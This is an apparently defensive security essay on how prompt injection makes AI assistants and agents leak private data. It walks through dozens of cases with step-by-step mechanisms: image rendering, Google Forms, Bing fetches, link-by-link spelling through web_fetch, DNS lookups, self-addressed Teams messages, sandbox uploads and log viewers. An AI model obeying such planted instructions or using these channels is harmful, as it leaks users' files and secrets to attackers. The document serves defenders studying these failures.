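An attacker who fails can usually try again. If a defence misses a share p of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker reaches a 50% chance after 69 attempts. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises that number to about 700, which is still a small number of emails to send.

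In Anthropic's hardest coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario, switching on the injection detectors cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. But repeated attempts still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38 without the detectors. The second comparison matters more for a confidential document, because one success is enough to leak it.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. In the same document, Anthropic reports that an earlier, weaker attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts with the detectors on. If these had been independent, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but they did so in only 18. VentureBeat cites an even larger gap for an older model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of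 the time, so ten independent attempts would have succeeded at least once 86% of the time, but the actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts.

An attacker's successes cluster on particular emails. A classifier with an average miss rate of 1% may always miss one particular email in a hundred and always catch the other 99. Sending the same email 100 times would then leave the attacker with a 1% chance of getting through, whereas sending 100 substantially different emails would raise the chance that at least one gets through to about 63%.

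An attacker can often reuse an attack that has worked once. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the most resistant, at least half worked again. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participants could see the agent's conversation and its responses, so they found working attacks more easily than an outsider would.

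Repeated attempts also make detection more likely. An attacker who doesn't care whose data they get can reduce that risk by sending one email to each of a thousand companies. If many of those companies use the same assistant, an email that works at one will probably work at others.

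## How displaying an answer can send data out

An attacker who plants instructions gains nothing until private data leaves the system. One way data can leave is through the display of the answer. A browser may have to contact other computers to display a formatted answer, and the answer's text determines which computers the browser contacts and what it sends them.

### From formatted text to a network request

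Most chat products let the model format its answers in Markdown, which the page converts into HTML, the language that browsers display. *Bing Chat*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how this works for an image. The model writes a line of Markdown that contains an image address, and the page turns the line into an image element with the same address. The browser then requests the image automatically, as in EchoLeak, and the request includes whatever the model wrote in the address. Websites commonly log the addresses that browsers request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the attacker only has to read a log.

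In Rehberger's 2023 demonstration, instructions planted in a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat send out a secret from further down the same page. An attacker could have planted such instructions in a reader's comment or an advertisement. The instructions also told the model to wait two turns before writing the image that leaked the secret.

The controller passes an ordinary answer to the page without making a tool call, so a guard that approves or blocks each tool call has nothing to examine. A designer who applied Willison's trifecta by listing an assistant's tools might conclude that the assistant can't communicate externally, even though the answer window lets it do so.

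An ordinary link is less dangerous because someone normally has to click it, but Slack, Discord and Teams fetch link previews automatically. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how a chatbot's message could leak data this way. Developers can turn these previews off for messages their app posts to Slack. In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor warned that OpenClaw had this weakness by default when used through Telegram. Here the messaging company's software makes the request, and the agent's developer may never have considered that software part of the agent.

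Formatting other than Markdown images can also load pictures. *Takedown* (2025) examined coding agents and found one whose diagram renderer would fetch an outside image named in a diagram without asking the user. A filter that checked only for Markdown images would have missed it. The paper also notes that the agent cannot tell whether the server it contacts is malicious.

### Restrictions on images since 2023

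In April 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described Roman Samoilenko's finding that a Markdown image could carry chat data out of ChatGPT. Rehberger reported the same weakness to Microsoft and OpenAI that month.

By mid-June, Microsoft had given Bing Chat a content security policy that allowed images from only a few hosts, including www.bing.com. Anthropic responded to a report about Claude in July by no longer loading such images automatically. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, the user had to click a "Show Image" button instead. This left the decision to the user but needed no list of trusted hosts.

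Google's chatbot Bard already had a policy when Rehberger tested it in September 2023, but the policy approved every host under google.com. Google lets anyone run small programs on one of those hosts, so Rehberger wrote one that copied any data it received in the address into a document. Google confirmed a fix in October. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* reports that the policy was unchanged and images still appeared after the fix, which suggests that Google had started filtering the addresses.

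OpenAI added its first restriction in December 2023. Before loading an image, the ChatGPT page checked with an OpenAI server whether the address was safe. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found them inconsistent. Rehberger set up 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, enough to send out the word "hi" one letter at a time. The check also ran only in the web page, so the iPhone app remained vulnerable to the original attack.

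In June 2024, GitHub stopped its Copilot Chat assistant from displaying Markdown images from untrusted domains in the VS Code editor. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists five earlier products with the same weakness, including Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

Under OpenAI's current rule, which it described in January 2026, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the address, not just its host, exactly matches one that a crawler has recorded on the public web. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations. For any other address, ChatGPT warns the user or tells the agent to look elsewhere. OpenAI reasons that an already public address is unlikely to contain a secret from a private conversation. This test is much better than relying on a website's reputation, but the choice of which public address to load can still carry information.

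### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, meetings and files. A link to this service can contain a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. The attacker wrote a link to a genuine Microsoft address and used the query to instruct Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. The victim only had to click the link, which could arrive by email or in a chat message.

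Copilot then searched the mailbox with the victim's permissions. An email's title alone can be valuable, since it may contain a security code for signing in to another service.

Microsoft had anticipated that an answer might contain dangerous HTML. A sanitizer, a program that makes such markup harmless, wrapped the answer in a code block so that the browser would display the markup as text. But Copilot streamed its answers, which means that the page displayed each piece as the model produced it. Events therefore happened in this order:

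1. Copilot began to stream an answer that contained an image element.
2. The browser added the element to the page and requested the image.
3. Copilot finished the answer.
4. The sanitizer wrapped the finished answer in a code block, and the image element became plain text.

The data had left at the second step. The final page looked as Microsoft intended, so a test that checked only finished answers would have suggested that the sanitizer worked.

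The page's content security policy still blocked images from the attacker's server, but it allowed every host under bing.com. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. The image in Copilot's answer had a Bing address that contained a second address, which was on the attacker's server and included the email's title. When the browser requested the image from Bing, as the policy allowed, Bing requested the second address and sent the title to the attacker. EchoLeak used the Teams preview service in the same way.

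Varonis argues that every part of its attack chain was necessary. Without the query in the link, the attacker could not have got an image element into the answer. If the sanitizer had run earlier, it would have neutralised the element, and without Bing's fetch, the policy would have blocked the request. Fixing any one of these would have stopped the chain Varonis built, but an attacker could have found substitutes for two of them. An email in the mailbox could probably have supplied the instructions, as in EchoLeak, and any other approved host that fetches outside addresses could have replaced Bing. The late sanitizer is harder to replace, because the attacker would have needed another way to get working markup onto the page.

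SearchLeak was a chained defect rather than an ordinary bug, because none of its three parts would have leaked an email alone. The sanitizer had a real fault, but that fault by itself would only have let a picture load briefly from an approved host. Bing did what an image search is supposed to do, although Varonis describes its fetch as a vulnerability. Accepting a query from a link is reasonable as long as the results stay on the employee's screen. If Microsoft had never promised to sanitize answers and had relied on the policy alone, the same leak would count as a pure composition vulnerability. The label identifies which team has something to repair, but is little help in judging how bad the leak is.

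Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. Its official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), records no exploitation and classifies the flaw as a command injection, a term for a fault in a single component. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as The Hacker News reported. Under the scoring formula, Microsoft's 6.5 would rise to exactly 7.5 if the attack were treated as needing no action by the victim, so the assessors may have disagreed only about whether to count the victim's click. Although the data left through Bing, Microsoft judged that the harm stayed within the vulnerable component, unlike its judgment for EchoLeak.

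Notion AI, an assistant in the document application Notion, had a similar timing fault. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which a CV with hidden instructions made the assistant add an image to a hiring document and put the document's text in the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside website only after it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so the user's answer made no difference. The service that handled Notion's vulnerability reports first closed this one as not applicable. Notion's team learned of the vulnerability when PromptArmor published in January 2026, and fixed it that night.

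### What approving a host approves

An allowlist of hosts controls where the browser sends its first request, but not what happens to the data afterwards. One can represent the difference as a graph. Draw a point for each host, and an arrow from host u to host v if data that someone sends to u can end up where v's owner can read it. If A is the set of approved hosts, the data can reach

R(A) = A together with every host that a path of arrows leads to from a host in A

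The browser enforces membership of A, but the data is safe only if the attacker is outside R(A).

Suppose an application has four hosts in its graph and approves two of them.

| Host | What it does with a request | Arrow to | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Returns a stored company picture | None | Yes |
| Resizer | Fetches a picture through Previews and shrinks it | Previews | Yes |
| Previews | Fetches a picture from any public address | Attacker | No |
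| Attacker | Logs every address it receives | None | No |

A contains Pictures and Resizer. The arrow from Resizer adds Previews, and the arrow from Previews adds Attacker, so R(A) contains all four hosts. The browser would block direct requests to Previews or Attacker. But the model can write an address on Resizer that contains an address on Previews, which contains an address on Attacker with the private data at the end. Resizer's owners could truthfully tell a reviewer that it contacts only another company host. Removing Resizer from the list reduces R(A) to Pictures alone. The company could also keep Resizer and limit Previews to addresses chosen by its own code, which would remove the arrow to Attacker.

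Superhuman, an email application, blocked images from unknown hosts but allowed them from docs.google.com, where Google Forms collects answers to questionnaires. A form's creator can make a link that already contains the answers, and requesting that link submits them. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a user who asked for a summary of the last hour's mail. One email, which the user didn't have to open, contained instructions for the assistant to offer a feedback form. The model put the contents of the other emails into the form's address and formatted the address as an image. When the browser requested the image, Google recorded the contents as a form response, which the attacker could read as the form's owner. A single answer from the assistant could leak the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40.

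The graph has an arrow from docs.google.com to the attacker because the attacker signs in and reads the form's responses, even though Google never contacts the attacker's server. A list of hosts can't block the attacker's form while permitting the company's own, because both are on docs.google.com.

This is very close to a pure composition vulnerability, because the browser enforced its policy, the display showed an image, and the form recorded a submission. Google Forms is arguably at fault, since by web convention a request that only fetches data should not change what is stored. But a host that followed this convention would still be unsafe if it showed its customers the requests they receive. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features three days later and had deployed its fixes by the time PromptArmor published in January 2026.

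In April 2026, months after OpenAI described its stricter rule for addresses, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's agent Codex could leak data by the same Google Forms route. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. Rehberger had warned in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that something like this could happen, because not every developer in a large company will know about a safeguard and use it.

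A host can also forward the browser to another address. Browsers apply a content security policy to the new address too, but ChatGPT's older safety check always passed bing.com, and Bing's search results use links that forward to other websites. Tenable's *HackedGPT* shows how an attacker could get Bing to index a page for each letter and then spell out data with the resulting links. OpenAI had not fixed this when Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) appeared. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrated that the same check passed windows.net, where anyone can open a Microsoft storage account and read that account's request logs. Rehberger later wrote that changes around August 2025 had stopped the attacks from that series of posts.

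An approved domain can change hands or gain new features while the list of approved domains stays the same. Salesforce's policy approved a domain that had expired, and researchers registered it and received customer data there, according to Willison's note on the flaw. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw. More routinely, a service's operator might add a feature that fetches images and not think to tell the companies that approved its host.

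Allowlists stop simple attacks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an allowlist on a small open model that could make web requests through a tool. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs without a defence and in none of the 30 with the list. However, the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's host that was plainly outside the list, and no approved host could pass data to it. They warn that redirects and compromised approved sites could defeat such a list in practice. Varonis advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible leak. This advice is sound, but it would not have caught Google Forms, which only had to store the data it received.

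### Closing the channel

The simplest way to close the image channel is to load no remote images in answers. GitHub did this for Copilot Chat on its website in August 2025, after a more permissive defence had failed. The earlier policy allowed images only from GitHub's own hosts. Images from elsewhere had to pass through Camo, a signed proxy of the kind that Reddy and Gujral recommend, so the model could not write a working address that contained a stolen secret.

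Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how to leak data without composing a new web address. The researcher had GitHub sign a separate address for each letter and symbol in advance, then listed these addresses in a hidden comment on a proposed code change. Copilot spelled out private text as a row of invisible images using those addresses. Every address was fixed and properly signed, but the order of the requests revealed the text.

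OpenAI's rule about public addresses has the same limit, since an attacker can publish many pages and wait for the crawler to find them. A choice among k addresses carries up to log₂ k bits of information. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so four requests are enough with 36 addresses (36⁴ is about 1.7 million), and two are enough with 1,000. Rehberger suggests refusing to fetch the same address twice in a session. That would make long leaks harder, but an attacker with 60 addresses, one for each digit in each position, could send the code without repeating any, and the requests could arrive in any order. At one character per request, however, a 2,000-character email would take 2,000 requests, which a cap on images per answer would easily prevent. OpenAI's rule therefore greatly improves protection for documents, but less so for short secrets.

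If a product displays images, it has to sanitize each piece of the answer before the browser can act on it. Waiting for the complete answer would be safe but would prevent streaming. A page can still stream most of the answer by holding back only an unfinished link or image until the sanitizer has processed it. This adds a slight delay and complicates the code, which has to handle every notation that can load something, including diagrams.

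A proxy can be safe if it never fetches an address that the model composed and its requests don't depend on the answer. For example, an application could copy a document's pictures to its own server when it first indexes the document, and let answers show only those copies. The outside server would then receive the same requests whatever private data was in the context, which is noninterference for this channel. However, the application would have to store many pictures that nobody asks for, some would be out of date, and the model could not show a picture from a page it had just found.

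Asking the user for approval is easier to build, but a prompt that names only the host would have done little to stop either SearchLeak or EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a better prompt that shows the user what information the assistant would send, though a user in a hurry may still approve the request.

ChatGPT's strictest setting is the optional Lockdown Mode. With it on, ChatGPT does not retrieve images from the web and may show none in ordinary answers. It browses only cached pages, and its research and agent modes are unavailable. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* recommends the setting only for people and organisations with sensitive data, and warns that leaks remain possible through connected apps and "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

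A restriction on the chat window also has to apply everywhere else that displays the model's text. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could email its user without approval, and images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the email.

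## How permitted tools can carry data out

An agent can also send data out through its tools. Whether a tool can leak data depends on what an outsider can observe when the agent uses it. The owner of a website, for instance, can see which of its pages an agent reads. Designers tend to describe a tool by its purpose, such as saying that it only reads, works only inside the company, or writes only to the user, but such a description can be accurate without ruling out a leak.

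### A read-only tool that spelled out a name

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reads web pages with a tool called web_fetch. The tool is read-only in the usual sense, since it requests pages and never submits forms or uploads files. But every request contains an address, and an address the model wrote could carry private data, as in the image leaks.

Anthropic anticipated this and, according to its developer documentation page *Web fetch tool*, doesn't allow Claude to construct addresses. Claude can fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it holds even when an attacker has fooled the model. Willison (2026) writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that he had been impressed by this design. Anthropic never presented it as complete protection. Willison (2025) noted in *Claude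 API* that when the tool launched in September 2025, Anthropic recommended it only for trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive.

The weak point was the links on pages Claude had already fetched. Claude needs to follow links to read something like a multi-page manual, but the owner of a page chooses its links.

In *The Memory Heist* (2026), the security researcher Ayush Paul used those links to get private data out of the Claude chat app. The app adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every new one, so private data is in the context even when the user asks about something trivial. Claude can also search the older conversations.

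Paul first asked Claude to open an address on Paul's own server that ended in Paul's name, and the tool blocked the request. Paul then built a website whose front page linked to a page for each letter. Each of those pages linked to pages that added one more letter, and the server generated them on demand. Every page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, which stood for a space. When Paul asked Claude to spell out the name, Claude followed ten links in a row, and the server's log showed the address growing by one character each time until it contained the full name.

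Paul had openly asked for this, which a victim would not do. For the attack, Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a security check, which included instructions for AI assistants to identify their users by browsing an alphabetical directory. The server showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person inspecting the site would not have seen it. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home town, and nothing in the visible conversation looked wrong. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post dyb wrote with AI help, Paul had never told Claude the home town, and Claude inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. If so, a filter that searched outgoing requests for stored facts would have missed the town.

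This was a pure composition vulnerability. The memory supplied the right user's data to that user's conversation, and web_fetch opened only addresses that its rule permitted. Willison reports that Anthropic has since fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched, and a French news report, *« Les gens leur confient tout »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), confirms this. Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes Claude less useful for reading anything split across several pages, but it removes the attacker's control over the list of choices.

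Developers who build their own products on Claude have to decide for themselves whether the web fetch tool may follow links from the pages it fetches. As of November 2026, it could still do so by default, according to the Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch 工具*. A newer setting lets developers turn this off.

According to the same page, the web_fetch rule has another gap: by default, it also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, even if a tool merely repeats text that Claude wrote. Suppose a developer adds a tool that runs Claude's code and returns whatever the code prints. Claude can then write an address containing private data, have the code print it, and fetch it, because the address has now appeared in a tool result. Neither tool is faulty, but the rule relies on where an address came from, and the code tool hides the fact that Claude wrote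 it. Anthropic advises developers to exclude such tools from the permitted sources.

### How much a choice reveals

As with approved image addresses, one choice among k links reveals up to log₂ k bits, so n choices reveal up to

n × log₂ k

With 27 links, each choice reveals log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Ten choices reveal about 47.5 bits, enough to identify one of roughly 206 trillion ten-character strings. dyb estimates that Paul's whole attack took about 30 choices and revealed about 143 bits. That is very little data, but a name, an employer and a home town are enough to answer some security questions.

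Anthropic lets developers limit the number of requests the tool can make, although there is no limit by default. But the attacker chooses k, and a larger k reduces the number of requests needed. A page with 729 links, one for each pair of characters, would let the agent spell the same ten characters in five requests. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which stops the agent from sending a whole document in one address. This restriction does little against a sequence of links, because the attacker's server can remember the earlier choices and give every page a short name.

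Detection has a similar weakness. dyb suggests watching for a rapid series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's version, but an attacker could avoid the pattern by giving the pages random names. A person reading those addresses would not see private data in them.

A tool call can leak private data to the extent that the agent's choice of call depends on that data. Noninterference would require no dependence at all, and limiting the agent to read-only tools falls far short of that. A read-only tool cannot change the system it queries, but its requests can still reveal private data to whoever receives them.

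Any choice that an outsider can observe is therefore a possible channel. dyb connects Paul's attack with computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 work on covert channels, which pass information through something not meant to carry it. dyb's post lists other channels available to an agent, such as the timing and order of its requests, which tool it calls, and how often.

Some of these channels remain after Anthropic's fix. An attacker who owns two pages that appear in the same search can still see which one Claude opens, which reveals one bit of information. Spelling out a name would take more pages than an attacker could easily get into the results, but one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company intends to accept an offer. The risk to ordinary users is too small to justify banning web search, but a company negotiating a takeover might want to keep web access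 out of any conversation that contains the plans.

### A message that goes only to the user

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's email, files and Teams chats. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages without asking when the only recipient was the user. Users had no setting to change this.

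The exception looks harmless, since a message to oneself gives nobody else access to anything. PromptArmor's attack turned it into a leak in these steps:

1. The user uploaded a skill, a file of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. An attacker had hidden five lines of their own among its 81.
2. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loaded the skill.
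3. Following the hidden lines, Cowork collected download links for the user's recent files. These links were pre-authenticated, which means that anyone who has the link can download the file without signing in.
4. Cowork sent the user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's website, with the download links in the images' addresses.
5. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and the attacker's server received the links.

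The attacker could then download the files. The chain worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, however the user worded the request. Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate, but five successes are unlikely to be a fluke. The agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more files when Cowork was set to use the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 than when Cowork chose the model automatically.

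The attack requires the user to install a stranger's skill, and the weak attacker in this report can't count on that. PromptArmor points out that other sources would work just as well. Its later guide for administrators, *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*, lists email as one of them, because Cowork can read incoming messages when it sorts the user's inbox.

A pre-authenticated link is short but can unlock a file of any size, so a channel that carries only a few hundred characters is enough to leak an entire spreadsheet. Limiting how much data leaves the system therefore offers little protection if the agent can obtain links or passwords that work for anyone.

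If separate teams had handled approvals, message display and file storage, each could have missed this leak. The approval team would have asked who receives each message and correctly concluded that a user may write to themselves. The storage team would have checked that only someone with access to a file can create a download link for it.

The display team had perhaps the most reasonable position. Email has contained outside images for decades, and they normally can't leak the recipient's secrets because the sender doesn't know them. A newsletter's image can reveal that someone opened the newsletter, but not what is in the reader's files. That reasoning stopped holding, with no change to the display code, once the sender was an agent that could read the recipient's files and took instructions from a stranger.

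The approval team was probably in the best position to notice the problem, because it had decided that one kind of message was safe. It would have had to consider both who receives the message and what happens when the user opens it, which depended on two other products. Microsoft had reason to check, since it had fixed the same image channel in Copilot's own answers after EchoLeak a year earlier. But a team can apply that lesson only if it sees an email to the user as another way of displaying the model's output.

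PromptArmor treats the problem as a design risk, not a specific bug, and observes that the agent's capabilities are harmless in isolation. That fits a pure composition vulnerability. However, Microsoft's documentation mentions no exception to the approval step for messages to oneself. If the documentation is taken as the standard for correct behavior, the approval step was defective and the leak was a chained defect.

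Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, also describes the leak, but neither account reports a fix. PromptArmor advises administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops the agent from obtaining the links. However, users of those sites then can't download or print the files, or open them in Word or Excel. Removing external images from every message an agent writes would restrict users much less. Microsoft would have to make this change, and the message would have to stay marked as the agent's work until Outlook or Teams displayed it.

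### Lookups, leftover tools and shared hosts

Software can send data to an outsider before it requests any page. To reach a host, a computer first looks up the host's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). It sends the host's name to a local server, which normally forwards the query to a name server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore see the names that computers look up under it. If one of those names contains private data, the lookup alone delivers that data to the attacker. A host name can be up to 253 characters, long enough to hold a customer's name and the value of a sale.

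In an attack they called SalesBleed, researchers at Zenity Labs used DNS in this way against Agentforce, Salesforce's system of agents for customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an outsider filled in a public enquiry form, which created a sales record containing hidden instructions. When an agent later processed the record, it looked up other customers' data and sent it out.

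Salesforce's Trusted URLs defence removes links to unapproved addresses from an agent's output. Salesforce began enforcing it for Agentforce on 8 September 2025, after the earlier leak through an expired domain, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. SalesBleed later got past the redaction and used name lookups as the sink, which a reviewer will miss if they check only which pages an agent can load. Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

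Atlassian lets an administrator disable web search for a whole organisation in Rovo, the agent in its workplace software, but this setting did not stop Rovo from opening web addresses. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* explains that the setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens search results. The remaining tool would open any address, including one the model had just written. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file made Rovo add the text of internal tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's website and open it.

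Turning off web search left Rovo's other web tool available, though an administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer reach the web. Even a setting that removed both tools would have left a way for data to leave, because Rovo could also load images in its answers. PromptArmor reported the vulnerability to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later.

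Claude's file interface raises a different problem because Anthropic itself owned the destination. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted internet access. The default setting allowed only "package managers", services programmers use to download software. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* pointed out that the list of permitted hosts also included Anthropic's developer interface, where anyone can open an account and upload files.

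In Johann Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Following them, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and used the attacker's access key to upload it to the attacker's account. The upload went to the same host as a legitimate one and differed only in the key. One upload could carry 30 megabytes. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude contact only the signed-in user's account, which is the right fix because it restricts which account receives the data, not just which host.

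Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* described another chain that used the same interface. Anthropic had fixed that chain's injection step by the time of publication and was still working on the rest, according to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*. dyb lists the file interface as hardened since then.

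Even a complete ban on outside traffic from a sandbox needs testing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (December 2026) reported that one of the attacks sent traffic out of a sandbox despite such a ban, which Microsoft had documented. The other two used an image address and a link to a saved file. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and Cato knew of no use of them in real attacks.

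### What a person can judge before approving

Many designers require the agent to ask the user for approval before it acts. This can work well if the request shows what data would leave and who would receive it. In several of these cases, an ordinary approval request would have shown neither.

| Action | What the user would probably see | What the user would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Claude follows a link | Another page on a coffee shop's website | The sequence of links spells out private data |
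| Cowork sends a message | The user's own name as the recipient | Opening the message sends file links to an outsider |
| Claude uploads a file | A host that belongs to Anthropic | The access key belongs to someone else's account |
| Rovo opens an address | An unfamiliar website, with ticket text in the address | Little else |

User approval would have been most likely to stop the leak in Rovo, which did not ask for it. A single request contained both the private text and the stranger's website, so the user could have seen both if the prompt showed the full address. But an attacker could have the model encode the text to look like the random codes in many ordinary addresses. The user would then have to refuse any address with an unexplained code, which would also block a good deal of legitimate browsing.

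More approval prompts would not have helped much with Claude's links. Leaking one name would have required the user to approve ten page visits, each of which looks like normal browsing. With random page names, even the tenth request would look innocent. Approving each action by itself has the same limit as an automatic check on each tool call, because both can miss a leak spread across several actions.

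Cowork's user received the message but had no safe way to inspect it. PromptArmor found that Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the message's content, even when the user expanded the entry. The user could read it only by opening the message in Teams, which triggered the leak. If Cowork had asked for approval and shown a formatted preview with the images loaded, the preview would have leaked the links. A safe preview would have to show the outside addresses as plain text and load nothing from them.

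Designers also exempt some actions so that users don't have to approve everything, and an attacker will look for a way to qualify for the exemption. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to fetch pages from a list of trusted sites without asking. This list was an allowlist and had the usual weaknesses of one. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* explains that Claude Code compared only the beginning of a host's name with the list, so a lookalike name could skip the approval step, even though that step itself worked. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

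Relying on the user to watch the agent and stop it is an even weaker defense. Embrace The Red notes that Anthropic gave this advice for Claude's code sandbox, but an upload can finish before the user understands what the code does. Rehberger's attack also mixed in harmless lines to make Claude less likely to treat the code as malicious, and these would probably distract a human reader too. Cowork also offers scheduled tasks for routine jobs like the weekly review in PromptArmor's demonstration, and nobody may be watching when they run.

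Ordinary code should build each approval request from the exact data and destination of the action. If the model writes the description, the attacker can influence that too. In the Cowork attack, the hidden instructions described the attacker's website as a service for making document previews, and a model that relied on that description would have repeated it to the user.

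## How logs and monitoring join the data path

Users often can't recognise a leak as it happens, so companies also record what their agents do and look for signs of trouble. This monitoring is part of the data path. It stores extra copies of private data, and it shows people with unusually wide access text that an outsider may have influenced. It is also used to detect suspicious traffic, though it usually covers only part of the path.

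### Copies in the log

Developers keep whole conversations to work out why an agent gave a strange answer. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a format for this that creates one record for each call to a model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* says a program may save prompts and answers but must let its operator turn this off, partly because users may type in personal information. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that the most mature add-on for recording calls to OpenAI's models saves no text until the developer enables it. NVIDIA warns users of its guardrail software that saved content includes the full text of prompts and responses, and advises them to save it only when they need it.

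A copy in the log doesn't inherit the permissions of the original. In the office assistant, the file search wouldn't return the memo with the company's highest price to a developer. But once an employee's question has brought the memo into the context, the same developer can read it in the log viewer. Deleting the memo doesn't delete this copy, and every later question that retrieves the memo adds another. No outsider has the price yet, but it can now leak from the log as well.

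### An answer that leaked after the application blocked it

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, published in January 2026, describes a leak of this kind. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can read their users' conversations on a log page that OpenAI provides. PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to verify customers' identities, with an assistant that answered questions about each customer. The assistant drew on six sources, including the customer's documents and text from the public web. An attacker had planted instructions in the web text.

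When a bank employee asked about the customer, the model followed those instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose address was on the attacker's website and included the customer's private data. As a defence against this, a second model checked each answer before the employee saw it. It flagged this answer, and the application didn't display it.

OpenAI's log kept the answer, and the flag gave a developer a reason to look at it. The log page displayed answers as formatted Markdown, so the browser requested the image when the developer opened the conversation, without the developer having to believe or click anything. That request sent the customer's passport and financial details to the attacker's server.

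The defence correctly kept a dangerous answer off the employee's screen, and the logging correctly recorded it, since developers need a record of blocked answers to investigate them. The fault was in the log page, which loaded an outside image from untrusted text. By itself, that fault would only have shown a developer a stray picture, so this was a chained defect. The defence also made the last step more likely, because developers are more likely to open a flagged conversation than an ordinary one.

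Other defences in the application would have had the same gap. A content security policy covers the application's own pages, not OpenAI's, and a program that strips images from answers before display leaves the logged original unchanged. PromptArmor shows an answer from the search assistant Perplexity that was almost empty after its images were stripped. A puzzled user might well mark such an answer as bad, which would send it for review, although PromptArmor did not demonstrate a leak from Perplexity. The same unsafe display appeared in the preview windows where developers test their agents and in a starter application from OpenAI.

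PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that screens vulnerability reports for OpenAI. After four follow-ups, Bugcrowd closed the report on 4 December as "Not applicable", much as had happened with Notion AI. OpenAI had not seen the report and learned of the flaw from PromptArmor's article. It confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on 22 January 2026, with a fix under way.

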